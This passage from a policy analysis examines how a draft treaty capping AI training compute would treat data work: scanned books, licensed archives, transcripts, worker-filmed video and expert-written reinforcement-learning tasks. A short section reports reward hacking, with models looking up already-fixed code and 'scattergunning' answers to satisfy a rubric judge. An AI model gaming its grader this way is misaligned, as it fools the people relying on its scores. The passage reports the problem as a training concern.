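where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The other is a rule of thumb for spending compute well, known as the Chinchilla rule after the DeepMind model that popularized it. It calls for about twenty tokens per parameter:

D = 20N.

Substituting this into the first formula gives C = 120N², so N is the square root of C/120. At the draft's cap of 10^24, C/120 is 8.3 × 10^21, so N is about 91 billion parameters. Twenty times that is 1.8 trillion tokens.

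That amount of text can be compared with two open corpora described in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). One is a pool of 240 trillion tokens containing all the text in Common Crawl before 2023. The other, DCLM-Baseline, is the 3.8 trillion tokens left after heavy filtering of that pool.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens read | Compared with DCLM-Baseline | Compared with the full pool |
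|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, the largest that needs no approval | 9.1 billion | 180 billion | 5 percent | 0.08 percent |
| 10^24 FLOP, the cap | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 48 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, far above the cap | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 5 times as much | 8 percent |

The bottom row shows why frontier developers worry about running out of good text. A model with a trillion parameters would need five times as much text as DCLM-Baseline contains, but a run at the cap would use less than half of that dataset. New bulk text of ordinary quality is therefore worth less under a cap, because the developer already has more good text than the run can use and must drop some of it to add more.

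The budget depends on the size of the model. Developers often train smaller models on more tokens than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. Within the cap, a developer could train a model with 20 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens, more than twice the whole of DCLM-Baseline. The developer could still repeat the corpus, because earlier work cited by Mohri and colleagues found that returns diminish only after about four passes. A large new corpus could replace some of that repetition, so volume would matter a little more for this kind of model.

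Mohri and colleagues also tested how much filtering matters. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the Common Crawl pool and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2 percent and 50 percent of it. They then trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time on each version. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but beat every filtered version with enough compute, because the large models had exhausted the small filtered sets and could still learn from poor text. Large models even benefited from extra web pages whose words had been shuffled into random order. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports a similar pattern for models trained on images with captions. The strictest filters worked best in the shortest runs, and looser filters worked best in runs twenty times longer.

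From these results, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the entire pool would start to beat using a standard filter at around 10^30 FLOP. The cap is a million times lower, so capped runs would still benefit from choosing text well. In that range, a developer gains from a new corpus mainly if it is better than the text it replaces or covers something that text leaves out.

The token budget also shows a limit of the September 2026 study. By the same formulas, a training run of 10^19 FLOP uses only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than even OpenWebText contains. The study's models rarely trained on the same text twice, so the experiment could compare the quality of corpora but could hardly detect the value of having more text.

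A simple calculation turns displacement into a multiplier. If new text takes up a share f of the token budget, and each new token teaches the model as much as v of the tokens it replaces, the multiplier is roughly 1 + f(v − 1). Suppose a library scans a million books of 75,000 words each, or about 100 billion tokens. In a run at the cap, they would fill 5.5 percent of the budget. If each token taught as much as two of those it replaced, the multiplier would be about 1.05. If each taught as much as ten, it would be about 1.5, roughly what a year of progress in data has added in the past. In a run of 10^22 FLOP, the same books would fill more than half the budget, and the multipliers would be about 1.5 and 5.9. The formula ignores diminishing returns, so the higher figures are probably too high. Even so, one collection can matter much more to the small runs that no one reviews than to the large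 runs that inspectors must approve.

### Estimating the effect of one corpus

An agency that wants a measured figure for a particular corpus could proceed as follows.

1. Work out the share of the token budget that the corpus could fill, both at 10^22 FLOP and at the cap. If the share is tiny and the material resembles ordinary web text, the formula above is enough and the agency can skip the experiment.
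2. Build a baseline mix from the best open text, strictly filtered. Comparing the corpus with a poor baseline would exaggerate its value, since a developer would have filtered the web anyway.
3. Build a test mix of the same length, in which the new corpus replaces the lowest-ranked part of the baseline.
4. Build a control mix in which similar material that is already public, such as books that are already online, replaces the same part. The difference between the test and control mixes is the gain from this particular collection, as opposed to the gain from adding more books of any kind.
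5. Train models on all three mixes at three or more sizes, for example 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP. Repeat each run from several random starting points, and tune the learning rate separately for each mix.
6. Test every model on broad benchmarks and on an exam in the corpus's own subject, after removing any test questions that appear in the corpus. Record loss on a fixed sample of outside text as well, because it varies less between runs than benchmark scores do.
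7. Convert the differences into multipliers with the baseline curve, and check whether the multiplier grows or shrinks with the size of the run.

The estimate takes a modest amount of compute. At the speed the drafters assume, sixteen H100 chips finish a run of 10^21 FLOP in about seventeen hours. Training three mixes at three sizes, with three random starts, takes about a week in total, and tuning might extend that to a few weeks.

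The agency should run the experiment itself or hire someone independent to run it. An applicant who ran it might be doing Restricted Research under the broad wording, and would also have a reason to make the gain look small. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a developer could make loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by leaving the training text in a different format from the test. Similar changes could hide the value of a dataset.

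Random variation between runs limits how small an effect the experiment can detect. Suppose that ten times more compute adds 8 points to a benchmark score, and that identical runs from different random starts vary by about 1 point. With three runs of each mix, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.27 in compute. A measured multiplier of 1.3 would be only weak evidence of any gain. Detecting the library's multiplier of 1.05 with reasonable confidence would take more than 200 runs of each mix.

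Extending the result from 10^21 FLOP to the cap adds a larger error, because the cap is a thousand times higher. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM quadrupled when compute grew thirtyfold, and Mohri and colleagues found that the ranking of filtered and unfiltered text reversed as training runs grew. Corpora usually differ less than architectures do, so a factor of two in either direction seems a reasonable margin of error for ordinary text. A corpus on a subject that the web barely covers needs a wider margin, at least for exams in that subject.

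Pre-training experiments also miss most of the value of material written for post-training. In Kaplan's figures, again as 机器之心 gives them, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same pre-training loss, 0.279, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on an index combining many benchmarks. Measuring the value of a set of expert problems requires a different ablation, in which two copies of one pre-trained model receive the same amount of reinforcement learning but only one practices on the new problems.

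For most scanned or transcribed collections, the estimated gain at the cap will be smaller than its error, so the right finding is "too small to measure." Such a gain is hard to call significant under the narrow wording. Under the broad wording, any improvement counts, and this finding can't rule one out because no practical experiment can show that a multiplier is exactly 1.

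## Digitized books, licensed archives and transcribed recordings

Libraries, publishers and broadcasters hold a great deal of material that AI developers cannot easily use, because it exists only on paper, behind a paywall or in audio recordings. Most of the steps in turning it into a training corpus are routine. Cleaning the text and choosing which parts to train on are harder to classify, because they come closest to AI research and a library can do them as well as an AI company can.

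### From the shelf to the text file

*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2025) describes the best-documented case, in which 983,004 Harvard Library volumes became a public dataset of about 242 billion tokens.

Google began digitizing Harvard's books in 2006 and had finished before the team started building the dataset, so the team only had to download the scans, which took at least fifteen days. It obtained 1,004,977 of the 1,075,899 volumes on Google's list, with 394 million scanned pages, and suspects that many of the missing volumes were never scanned. A restriction on new scanning would have made no difference, because the scans had existed for years. The text became available for training when Harvard released it in 2025.

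Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts a picture of a page into text. It works well on plain prose and badly on tables, maps and sheet music. Google had supplied OCR text along with the scans, and it averaged 88 out of 100 on Google's own quality measure. The remaining problems were mostly with layout. The text kept the line breaks and hyphens of the printed page, and page numbers and running titles appeared in the middle of sentences. The Harvard team trained a small model to classify each line as part of a paragraph, a heading, a page number or noise. The model matched the test labels only 71 percent of the time, but combined with some simple rules it was good enough to help rebuild the paragraphs. Processing 860,000 volumes this way took about five days on a single Apple M4 Max, a chip found in high-end laptops, so an inspectorate that counts AI chips would not notice such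 work.

Newer OCR systems use a model that looks at the whole page and transcribes it. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), an account of how the AI platform company extracted text from PDF files, gives a speed of about five pages a second on one H100 chip. At that rate, sixteen chips would need about eight weeks to reprocess all of Harvard's pages. These models sometimes produce names, tables or whole pages that aren't in the original, and these errors are hard to spot. A few of them are probably acceptable to a developer but would be a problem for a historian who quoted one.

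The Harvard team computed a short fingerprint for each volume, using a method that gives nearly identical texts the same fingerprint. The team found 41,366 volumes, or 3.8 percent of the collection, that probably repeat another. It published the list but left the duplicates in so that users could decide whether to remove them, since a scholar comparing two printings needs both. A developer would also compare the books with text it already had, and nobody has published how much of the collection would remain after removing the overlap.

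The team checked each volume's copyright status in the records of HathiTrust, a digital library that keeps its own copy of Harvard's scans. HathiTrust listed 983,510 volumes as free of copyright (at least in the United States), 16,902 as protected and about 75,000 as unknown. Harvard released the copyright-free volumes, except for about 500 with no usable text. At launch, users had to accept a noncommercial licence and give contact details, and Harvard held back the page images. Microsoft and OpenAI supported the work with gifts.

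The 242 billion tokens are about 13 percent of the 1.8 trillion that a run at the draft's cap can process, and more than the 180 billion that a run at 10^22 FLOP can. The count depends on the tokenizer, and totals for the full collection, including volumes that Harvard did not release, ranged from 248 billion to 312 billion. Only 44 percent of the tokens are English, and at least 60 percent of the volumes date from 1820 to 1920. If a model learned twice as much from each token as from the web text it replaced, the collection would have a compute multiplier of about 1.13 at the cap. If it learned less from Victorian sermons and OCR errors than from good web pages, a sensible developer would leave most of the collection out.

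In August 2026 the same group published a cleaner version with 217 billion tokens, described in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026). They removed repeated pages, page numbers and running titles, but labelled most other things instead of deleting them, including title pages, indexes, repeated passages and the language of each paragraph. The usual cleaning software is designed for web pages, and a filter that kept only English would discard half the collection. The team also scored every paragraph by how well a small language model predicts it, which is similar to how developers sort good training text from bad.

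The release included software as well as the text. Publishing Harvard's books did not improve anyone's methods, but the software arguably does, and the term "data curation" in the broad wording describes the software well.

### Buying books to train on

Anthropic went through the same steps for a different purpose. The fullest account is the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in the copyright case Bartz v. Anthropic. In 2021 and 2022 the company downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model, but it grew uneasy about the piracy. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to large publishers about licences and let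 the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books from distributors and retailers, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages to size, scanned them and threw the paper away.

*Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for a contractor to scan between 500,000 and two million books in six months. At 75,000 words a book, that is 50 to 200 billion tokens, or 3 to 11 percent of the budget at the cap. The company spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books within about a year, according to the Washington Post report quoted in beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up’s plan to scan and dispose of millions of books*. That suggests a cost of perhaps ten or twenty dollars a book. Piracy cost the company much more, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, under a $1.5 billion settlement that a judge approved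 in July 2026 (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026).

After the scanning, engineers browsed the digital library by language, subject and author and copied the books they thought best into training mixes. They compared the effects of using more, fewer and different books, and kept revising the mix. Two models trained on purchased books, each on only a fraction of them. Under the broad wording, these comparisons are clearly an attempt to improve data curation, regardless of what an official decides about the contractors who ran the cutting machine.

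Judge William Alsup observed in his order that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books, but would have had to spend more on staff writers, on engineers to improve bad examples, or on energy for more rounds of training. A compute cap takes away the option of more training, so a developer under a cap would have a stronger reason to buy books or hire writers than Anthropic had in 2024.

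Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. He ruled that replacing a purchased paper copy with a digital one was also fair use, for the separate reason that it only saved space and made the book searchable. He found that the pirated library was not fair use. An official could likewise judge the library and the training separately, though Alsup was ruling on authors' rights and the draft agreements are about AI capability.

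Outsiders seldom recognize this kind of buying. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam or phishing’* (Sataua, 2026) describes an email to Pieter de Vries, an antiquarian bookseller in Haarlem. A company called 2077AI wanted quotes for 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021, with shipping to China. The email didn't mention AI training, and the company did not respond when Sataua asked why it wanted the books. ISBNdb, which sells data about books, advertised bulk purchases of up to a million volumes for AI developers, then removed the pages and said it had never launched the service. An agency that tried to control collection at this stage would have to police the second-hand book trade.

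### Archives under licence

An official can learn more from the terms of an archive licence than from its price, because the terms settle which models may train on the archive, for how long, and whether anyone else can use it. Few developers publish these terms. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) cites a reported $60 million a year for access to the discussion site Reddit, which has agreements with OpenAI and Google. Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* mentions AI deals that the book publishers HarperCollins and Wiley made in 2024, but gives no terms.

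More is public about Norway, where the law requires publishers to deposit copies of their work with the National Library. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the library has digitized almost all books in Norwegian and around 85 percent of the newspapers ever published in the country. For paywalled articles and pages that had scanned badly, the library made separate agreements with partners including the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the newspaper groups Amedia and Schibsted. The rights holders consented to a research project, and the researchers agreed not to release any model trained on the protected works.

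The researchers had also trained models on text they believed they could share freely, including some newspapers covered by an older permission for "language technology use". When they showed their partners the results, some rights holders demanded that the permission be reinterpreted in light of generative AI. The team had to drop about a billion words of newspapers and train replacement models, which performed about as well. Even if a treaty permits the work, an archive that a library cleared years ago for one kind of software may be unavailable for another.

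### What books and newspapers add to a model

The Norwegian government asked the National Library for evidence to base a compensation scheme for authors on. With two universities, the library built a base corpus of 40 billion words that left out publishers' books and newspapers, and an extended corpus of 82 billion words that included them. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each corpus, using about 256 billion tokens for each model, or roughly three passes through the base corpus and two through the extended one. They then trained copies of the base model for another 10,000 steps, each on a different part of the publishers' material. They scored all the models on 28 tasks in Norwegian, such as summarizing, translating and answering questions about the world.

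| Material added | Average change from the base model |
|---|---|
| All publishers' books and newspapers, from the start of training | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers only | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books only | +3.22% |
| Fiction only | −1.40% |

Nine billion words of newspapers gave about twice the gain of 12 billion words of nonfiction books, so word count was a poor guide to the benefit. Fiction lowered the average score but made the models' writing more varied. The researchers acknowledge that judging fiction's contribution properly would require new tests of skills such as creative writing.

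The design probably makes the publishers' material look more useful than it is. The researchers kept the proportions of the languages steady, so the extended corpus also contains more Swedish, Danish, Icelandic and English text, and only about 26 billion of its 42 billion extra words come from publishers. The other models in the table also trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model, which may account for some of their gain.

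The researchers also started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English text, and trained it further on each corpus. The publishers' material then made very little difference. The researchers suggest that the model had already been trained on so much text that more brought diminishing returns, or that its undisclosed training data already included similar works. Developers under a halt could start from existing models, so this very small gain is probably the better guide to what a library's files would add. Training the finished models on nearly 5,000 example instructions also narrowed the gap between the two corpora.

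Each of the main runs took about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, counting six operations per parameter for each token. That is just above the size at which the November agreement requires a report containing all the training data. A national library repeating the experiment would need to show inspectors newspaper articles that it holds under research licences.

Jia and Nagaraj studied the question using commercial models, whose developers mostly keep their training data secret. They used Books3, a collection of about 195,000 pirated books that a programmer had put online for training language models. Of the 12,916 books in their sample, 6,349 were in Books3. They gave each model short passages with a character's name blanked out and asked for the name. Comparing the scores directly could mislead, because the pirated books may differ from the others in ways that also affect the score. Jia and Nagaraj therefore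 used publication year, since books from some years were much likelier to end up in Books3 than books from others. If publication year affects scores only through inclusion in Books3, the difference in scores can be attributed to inclusion.

A book's inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by 21 to 23 percent for OpenAI's GPT models and by 7 to 9 percent for Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama model. It had no detectable effect for the smaller Llama model. The gains were much larger for less popular books, which web pages seldom summarize or quote. The figure for Claude may be too low because Claude may have trained on some of the books in the comparison group. The US District Court found that Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from other pirate libraries.

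In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag objects that supplying a missing name tests whether a model remembers a particular book, which has little to do with translating, summarizing or reasoning. Jia and Nagaraj themselves call the test narrow. Under the narrow wording, Sag's objection seems decisive, because a model that can name a minor character in a forgotten novel has not gained general ability. At 75,000 words a book, Books3 would also fill only about 1 percent of a run at the cap. But the result for obscure books still shows that a large model learns something from a text with few substitutes that it does not pick up elsewhere. Many library and archive holdings are texts of that kind.

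PDF files are the largest source of book-like text that developers have recently opened up. They make up only about 0.6 percent of the files in Common Crawl, the public web archive, but they tend to be long, dense documents such as reports and manuals. Until 2025 the archive truncated any file above one megabyte, which cut off many PDFs. Hugging Face tried to re-download 303 million incomplete files and recovered 137 million usable ones. After extraction and cleaning, it had about 3 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as Harvard's collection and more than a training run at the cap can process. *Dolma 3*, an online digest of the training corpus behind the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3, puts scientific PDFs at 805 billion tokens, or 13.6 percent of the pre-training mix.

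Hugging Face extracted text from the same documents with several programs, trained small models on each version and compared their scores. The choice of program affected the scores, and the best one was almost eight times slower than a close rival. Deleting every table scored better than the other ways of handling tables, but the engineers suspected that this was partly because only two of their tests involved tables, so they kept the tables and repaired the broken ones. These experiments compare ways of extracting text and do not show what PDFs add to a corpus that lacks them. PDFs do make scanning look less important, because they give a developer trillions of tokens of similar material without cutting up any books.

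### Speech and video

Speech recognition software divides a recording into short slices, measures the strength of the sound at each frequency, and passes the measurements to a model that predicts the words. The transcript can then go through the same cleaning as any other text, although the software often makes mistakes with names, overlapping voices and unfamiliar accents.

In April 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos with its own speech recognizer, Whisper, and trained GPT-4 on the transcripts. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much the transcripts helped. At 150 words a minute, a million hours of speech contains 9 billion words, or about 12 billion tokens. That is under 1 percent of the tokens in a training run at the cap and about 7 percent of those in a run at 10^22 FLOP. Even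 if a model learned as much from each token as from ten tokens of web text, the compute multiplier at the cap would be only about 1.06. A linguist with a hundred hours of recordings has about 900,000 words, which would supply less than a millionth of the tokens for a run at the cap.

Video contains more than speech, and developers now want footage of people using their hands. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, has launched a platform where gig workers film physical tasks from their own point of view. The startup says its customers include three frontier AI laboratories. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes visitors handing out GoPro cameras and smart glasses to workers at a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. One worker, Shoba Kirubakaran,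 who earns $90 a month, had worn a camera three times before she learned from NPR's reporter that the recordings would train robots.

The narrow wording gives robotics for specific tasks as an example of permitted research, so footage for an apron-packing robot should be exempt. The same footage loses the exemption if a frontier laboratory trains a general-purpose model on it, though it stays lawful unless the gain in general capability is significant. An official would find that gain hard to estimate, because the token budget for text does not apply to video and the text benchmarks in an ordinary ablation would probably miss what a model learned about folding cloth. The broad wording has no exemption, so the question becomes whether paying people to film themselves counts as "data generation". The argument that it does is stronger than for a scanned book, because the footage is new and people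 make it specifically for training.

The ban on assisting Banned Research does not exempt people who help unknowingly, which matters here too because Kirubakaran did not know what the camera was for.

### The same files in scholars' hands

Most of these files have uses that predate chatbot training. In his order, Alsup describes the uses at issue in the earlier lawsuits over Google's scanning, which included searching for information about books, giving copies to readers who cannot use print, and keeping a backup in case a library lost the original. Transcripts similarly let deaf people follow a broadcast and let a historian search a thousand interviews for one place name.

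Cargnelutti and colleagues cite research showing that a few million tokens can make an important difference to a model of a language with few written resources, and they detected more than a million tokens each in 230 languages in Harvard's collection. The collection has fewer than thirty books in each of 168 languages that Lowry-Duda and colleagues processed, and a filter built to produce the best English chatbot would delete all of those books.

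Researchers have also begun to train language models on historical English alone. Lowry-Duda and colleagues describe two that use Harvard's books. TypewriterLM has 7.2 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written before 1913, nearly all of them from Harvard. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens written before 1931. By the six-operations rule, one pass through the training data takes about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP for TypewriterLM and 2 × 10^22 for talkie-1930, so only talkie-1930 would need approval from US and Chinese inspectors. Neither model could contain information about anything later than its sources, and it is hard to see how either would bring superintelligence closer.

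A third model, K2-V2, is a general reasoning model whose developers used Harvard's books as examples of long documents. The books suit that purpose because they average more than 200,000 tokens, far more than a web page. All three developers could start from the same public files, so an official could not tell from the files alone which kind of model they were for.

### A national library, with and without a sponsor

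A national library might scan its books and newspapers with equipment it already owns, run standard OCR and put the text online. On the more natural reading of Article VIII, neither wording restricts this. If a strict official called it data curation, the broad wording would restrict the programme if it produced any gain at all, and the narrow wording would restrict it only if the gain were significant, which is unlikely at this scale. The Norwegian publishers' material comes to roughly 35 billion tokens, or 2 percent of a run at the cap. If each of those tokens were as useful as two of the ones it replaced, the multiplier would be about 1.02.

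The library's later work with the text is more likely to count as Restricted Research. Cleaning software like Harvard's could make training slightly cheaper for anyone who adopts it, which is enough under the broad wording. The Norwegian experiments are even more likely to count, because they tested which kinds of text improve a model. A librarian who published the finding that newspapers improve a model and fiction does not could be doing Restricted Research. Under the narrow wording, neither project comes near the threshold.

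Suppose an AI company pays for the same programme. The source of the money is not part of the test in either version of Article VIII, and a gift need not change the work. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, gave money to Harvard, and anyone who accepted the licence could download the text. The decision depends on what the sponsor gets in return. If the company chooses the books by testing which ones help its models, the scanning becomes one stage of a curation experiment. If it receives a private copy, the scholarly benefits shrink and the whole gain goes to one developer. The library would also be supplying that developer directly, which may count as assistance if the developer does Banned Research.

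| Programme | Broad wording | Narrow wording |
|---|---|---|
| Library scans its own holdings and publishes the text | Unrestricted on the natural reading | Unrestricted |
| Library writes and publishes better cleaning software | Restricted if it helps training at all | Unrestricted unless the gain is large |
| Library trains models to find out which texts help | Restricted | Unrestricted at the gains found in Norway |
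| AI company pays, library chooses the books and publishes the text | As for the library's own programme | As for the library's own programme |
| AI company pays, chooses books by their effect on its models and keeps the text | Restricted | Depends on the estimated gain, and on whether the company designed the corpus to evade the compute limits |

The last case deserves the most attention when the sponsor plans small training runs. A million books would supply more than half the data for a run of 10^22 FLOP, and nobody reviews runs of that size. Recent textbooks are also much more likely than Victorian ones to teach a model something useful.

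An official checking a sponsored programme should ask for the contract, the list of books, and a record of who compiled the list and when. If the library chose the books before the sponsor got involved, the official can judge the programme as the library's own. If the list came from the sponsor's training experiments, the official should review those experiments too.

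## Paying experts to write and grade training material

Much of the training material that AI developers now buy is made to order, unlike the books in Harvard's collection, which existed before anyone thought of training a model on them. Developers pay data companies, which hire lawyers, physicians and engineers to write tasks for models to practice on and criteria for grading the results.

### Four kinds of expert work

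The simplest material an expert can write is an example answer. A physician writes a good reply to a patient's question, and the developer trains the model on that reply much as it does on text in pre-training, so the model learns to imitate the physician.

Preference judgments take less writing. The model produces two replies, and the physician picks the better one. A single choice provides very little information, so the developer collects many thousands and trains a second model on them to predict which reply people would prefer. That second model then scores the first model's replies during reinforcement learning. However, a preference does not show what was wrong with the losing reply.

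A rubric supplies that detail because a reply either meets or fails each criterion. Another language model, called the judge, usually checks each reply against each criterion. Once the expert finishes the rubric, the developer can use it to score any number of replies without the expert's further help.

The most elaborate product is the reinforcement learning environment. In January 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter published Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people at environment startups and AI developers. Barber and Denain define an environment by the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. In one of their examples, the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates on a copy of the Airbnb website. A grader, which may be a short program or a judge with a rubric, then checks the answer. One copied website can support hundreds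 of tasks.

### From a lawyer's desk to a training signal

Mercor, a data company in San Francisco, published an example of the whole process in *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026). In the example, a lawyer must check whether a company's payments to its shareholders comply with US tax law. The company is an S corporation, so its owners pay personal income tax on its profits and it must pay them in proportion to their shares.

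The task needs a "world", a simulated set of files like those a lawyer would receive. This one holds shareholder agreements, a schedule of payments, the form on which the company chose its tax status, and the relevant part of the tax code. The files show that one shareholder received too much in 2022 and 2024. The lawyer writes the instruction and then the rubric, which might require a memo to conclude that the company is not compliant, name the overpaid shareholder, give both years and cite the right section of the code. According to Epoch AI, a task on Mercor's benchmark has about four criteria on average and would take a professional 1.8 hours.

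The rubric then needs testing, since a vague criterion gives random scores. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Surge AI, one of Mercor's competitors, does this. The rubric's author grades a reference reply by hand, compares the result with the judge's verdict, and rewrites the criterion if they disagree. The author also edits the reply so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion, which told the model to avoid alliteration in a poem, failed because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration. A second expert reviews the finished work.

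Training can now begin. The model attempts the task several times, perhaps 16, and the judge scores each attempt. Mehta and colleagues compute the score, or reward, as

r = (share of required criteria met) + α × (share of bonus criteria met) − β × (share of penalty criteria violated),

where α and β set the weight of the extras. In their main experiment both were zero, so the reward was simply the fraction of criteria met. A memo that met three of the four criteria above would score 0.75. If the average attempt scored 0.5, the training program would make the tokens in that memo more likely and the tokens in below-average memos less likely.

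A model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passed it about 70 percent of the time. The same task can thus be useful for training one developer's model and useless for training another's.

Foody and colleagues compared a model's work on the S corporation before and after training on 874 expert tasks. The untrained model accepted the payment schedule without question and wrote a professional-looking memo that wrongly found the company in substantial compliance. The trained model spent nine steps reading the tax code, ran short programs to check the payments, and found the overpaid shareholder.

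### Who buys the work and what it costs

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 percent came from companies that build general-purpose models. These figures come from a July news report on a financial document, summarized in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 people a total of more than $4 million a day. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

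In November the company's chief executive announced $750 million of new investment at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The company also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win customers, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Under the November agreement, that office could be awkward for the United States and China, because a firm based in one would be improving models in the other. If the work were Banned, an American lawyer writing rubrics for a developer in Shanghai would be assisting Banned work across a border.

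Mercor has many rivals. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counts more than 35 companies that sell environments and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites at about $20,000 each. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave these prices:

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; $20,000 is possible but rare |
| A detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
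| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Barber and Denain also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. At these prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks.

Good tasks are harder to obtain than the money to pay for them. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and checking their work was hard, and a researcher worried about contractors who let a chatbot do the writing. The concern interviewees raised most often was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair some code may look up a later version that somebody has already fixed. Mercor (2026) had to rebuild the judge for its own benchmark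 because models were "scattergunning", or covering many possible answers so that one might satisfy the criterion. An official therefore can't infer much from the size of a contract, because a large set of badly checked tasks may teach a model only to fool its grader.

Developers first wanted mathematics and coding tasks, but they increasingly want ordinary office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, and longer tasks that run across several programs. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and another said that these tasks were easy to make and did not improve other skills as much.

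### What two thousand tasks did to a model

In the most informative experiment, the startup Applied Compute trained GLM-4.7, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents*, report that the training used almost 2,000 of Mercor's tasks, all from corporate law, management consulting and corporate finance. They tested the trained model on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks written by professionals in the same three fields (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). The model rose from 17th place to fourth by average score and ranked first in corporate law, where it completed 26.6 percent of tasks at the first attempt.

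That could have meant only that the model had learned one company's style of task. Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, therefore tried it on tests that were not part of its training:

| Test | What it measures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional work in 44 occupations | 55.0% | 62.7% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 software applications | 26.5% | 34.6% |
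| APEX | Professional questions with the files supplied and no tools | 52.5% | 58.2% |

The trained model also improved on the medical part of APEX, scoring 64.8 percent and ranking fourth, although none of its training tasks were medical. Robinson attributed the improvement to working habits. In one diagnostic report, the untrained model recommended a colonoscopy without mentioning biopsies, while the trained model included such details. Foody and colleagues found no significant change on two difficult academic exams, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. The training seems to have made the model more thorough without teaching it new facts.

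Mercor sells the data it was testing, and the GDPval figure comes from a single run. The trained model's final answers were also about three times as long as before. Foody and colleagues argued that the model was not scattergunning, and noted that the untrained model often gave up with a short message saying it could not find the files. But they wrote this months before Mercor rebuilt its judge to catch scattergunning, so some of the gain on APEX-Agents may be an artifact of the grading. GDPval is less open to that objection because specialists judge the answers.

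Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger model, Qwen3.5, with 1,928 tasks. Training raised the share of APEX-Agents tasks the model completed on its first attempt from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. Most of the gain remained when the researchers replaced the software that connects the model to its tools, and scores also rose on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Mercor released the training program and the finished model but not the 1,928 tasks, so outsiders can check the scores but would need their own tasks to repeat the training. The trained model still scored far below the best commercial model, Gemini 4 Argon, which Mercor lists at 82.4 percent. The benchmark has changed since, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

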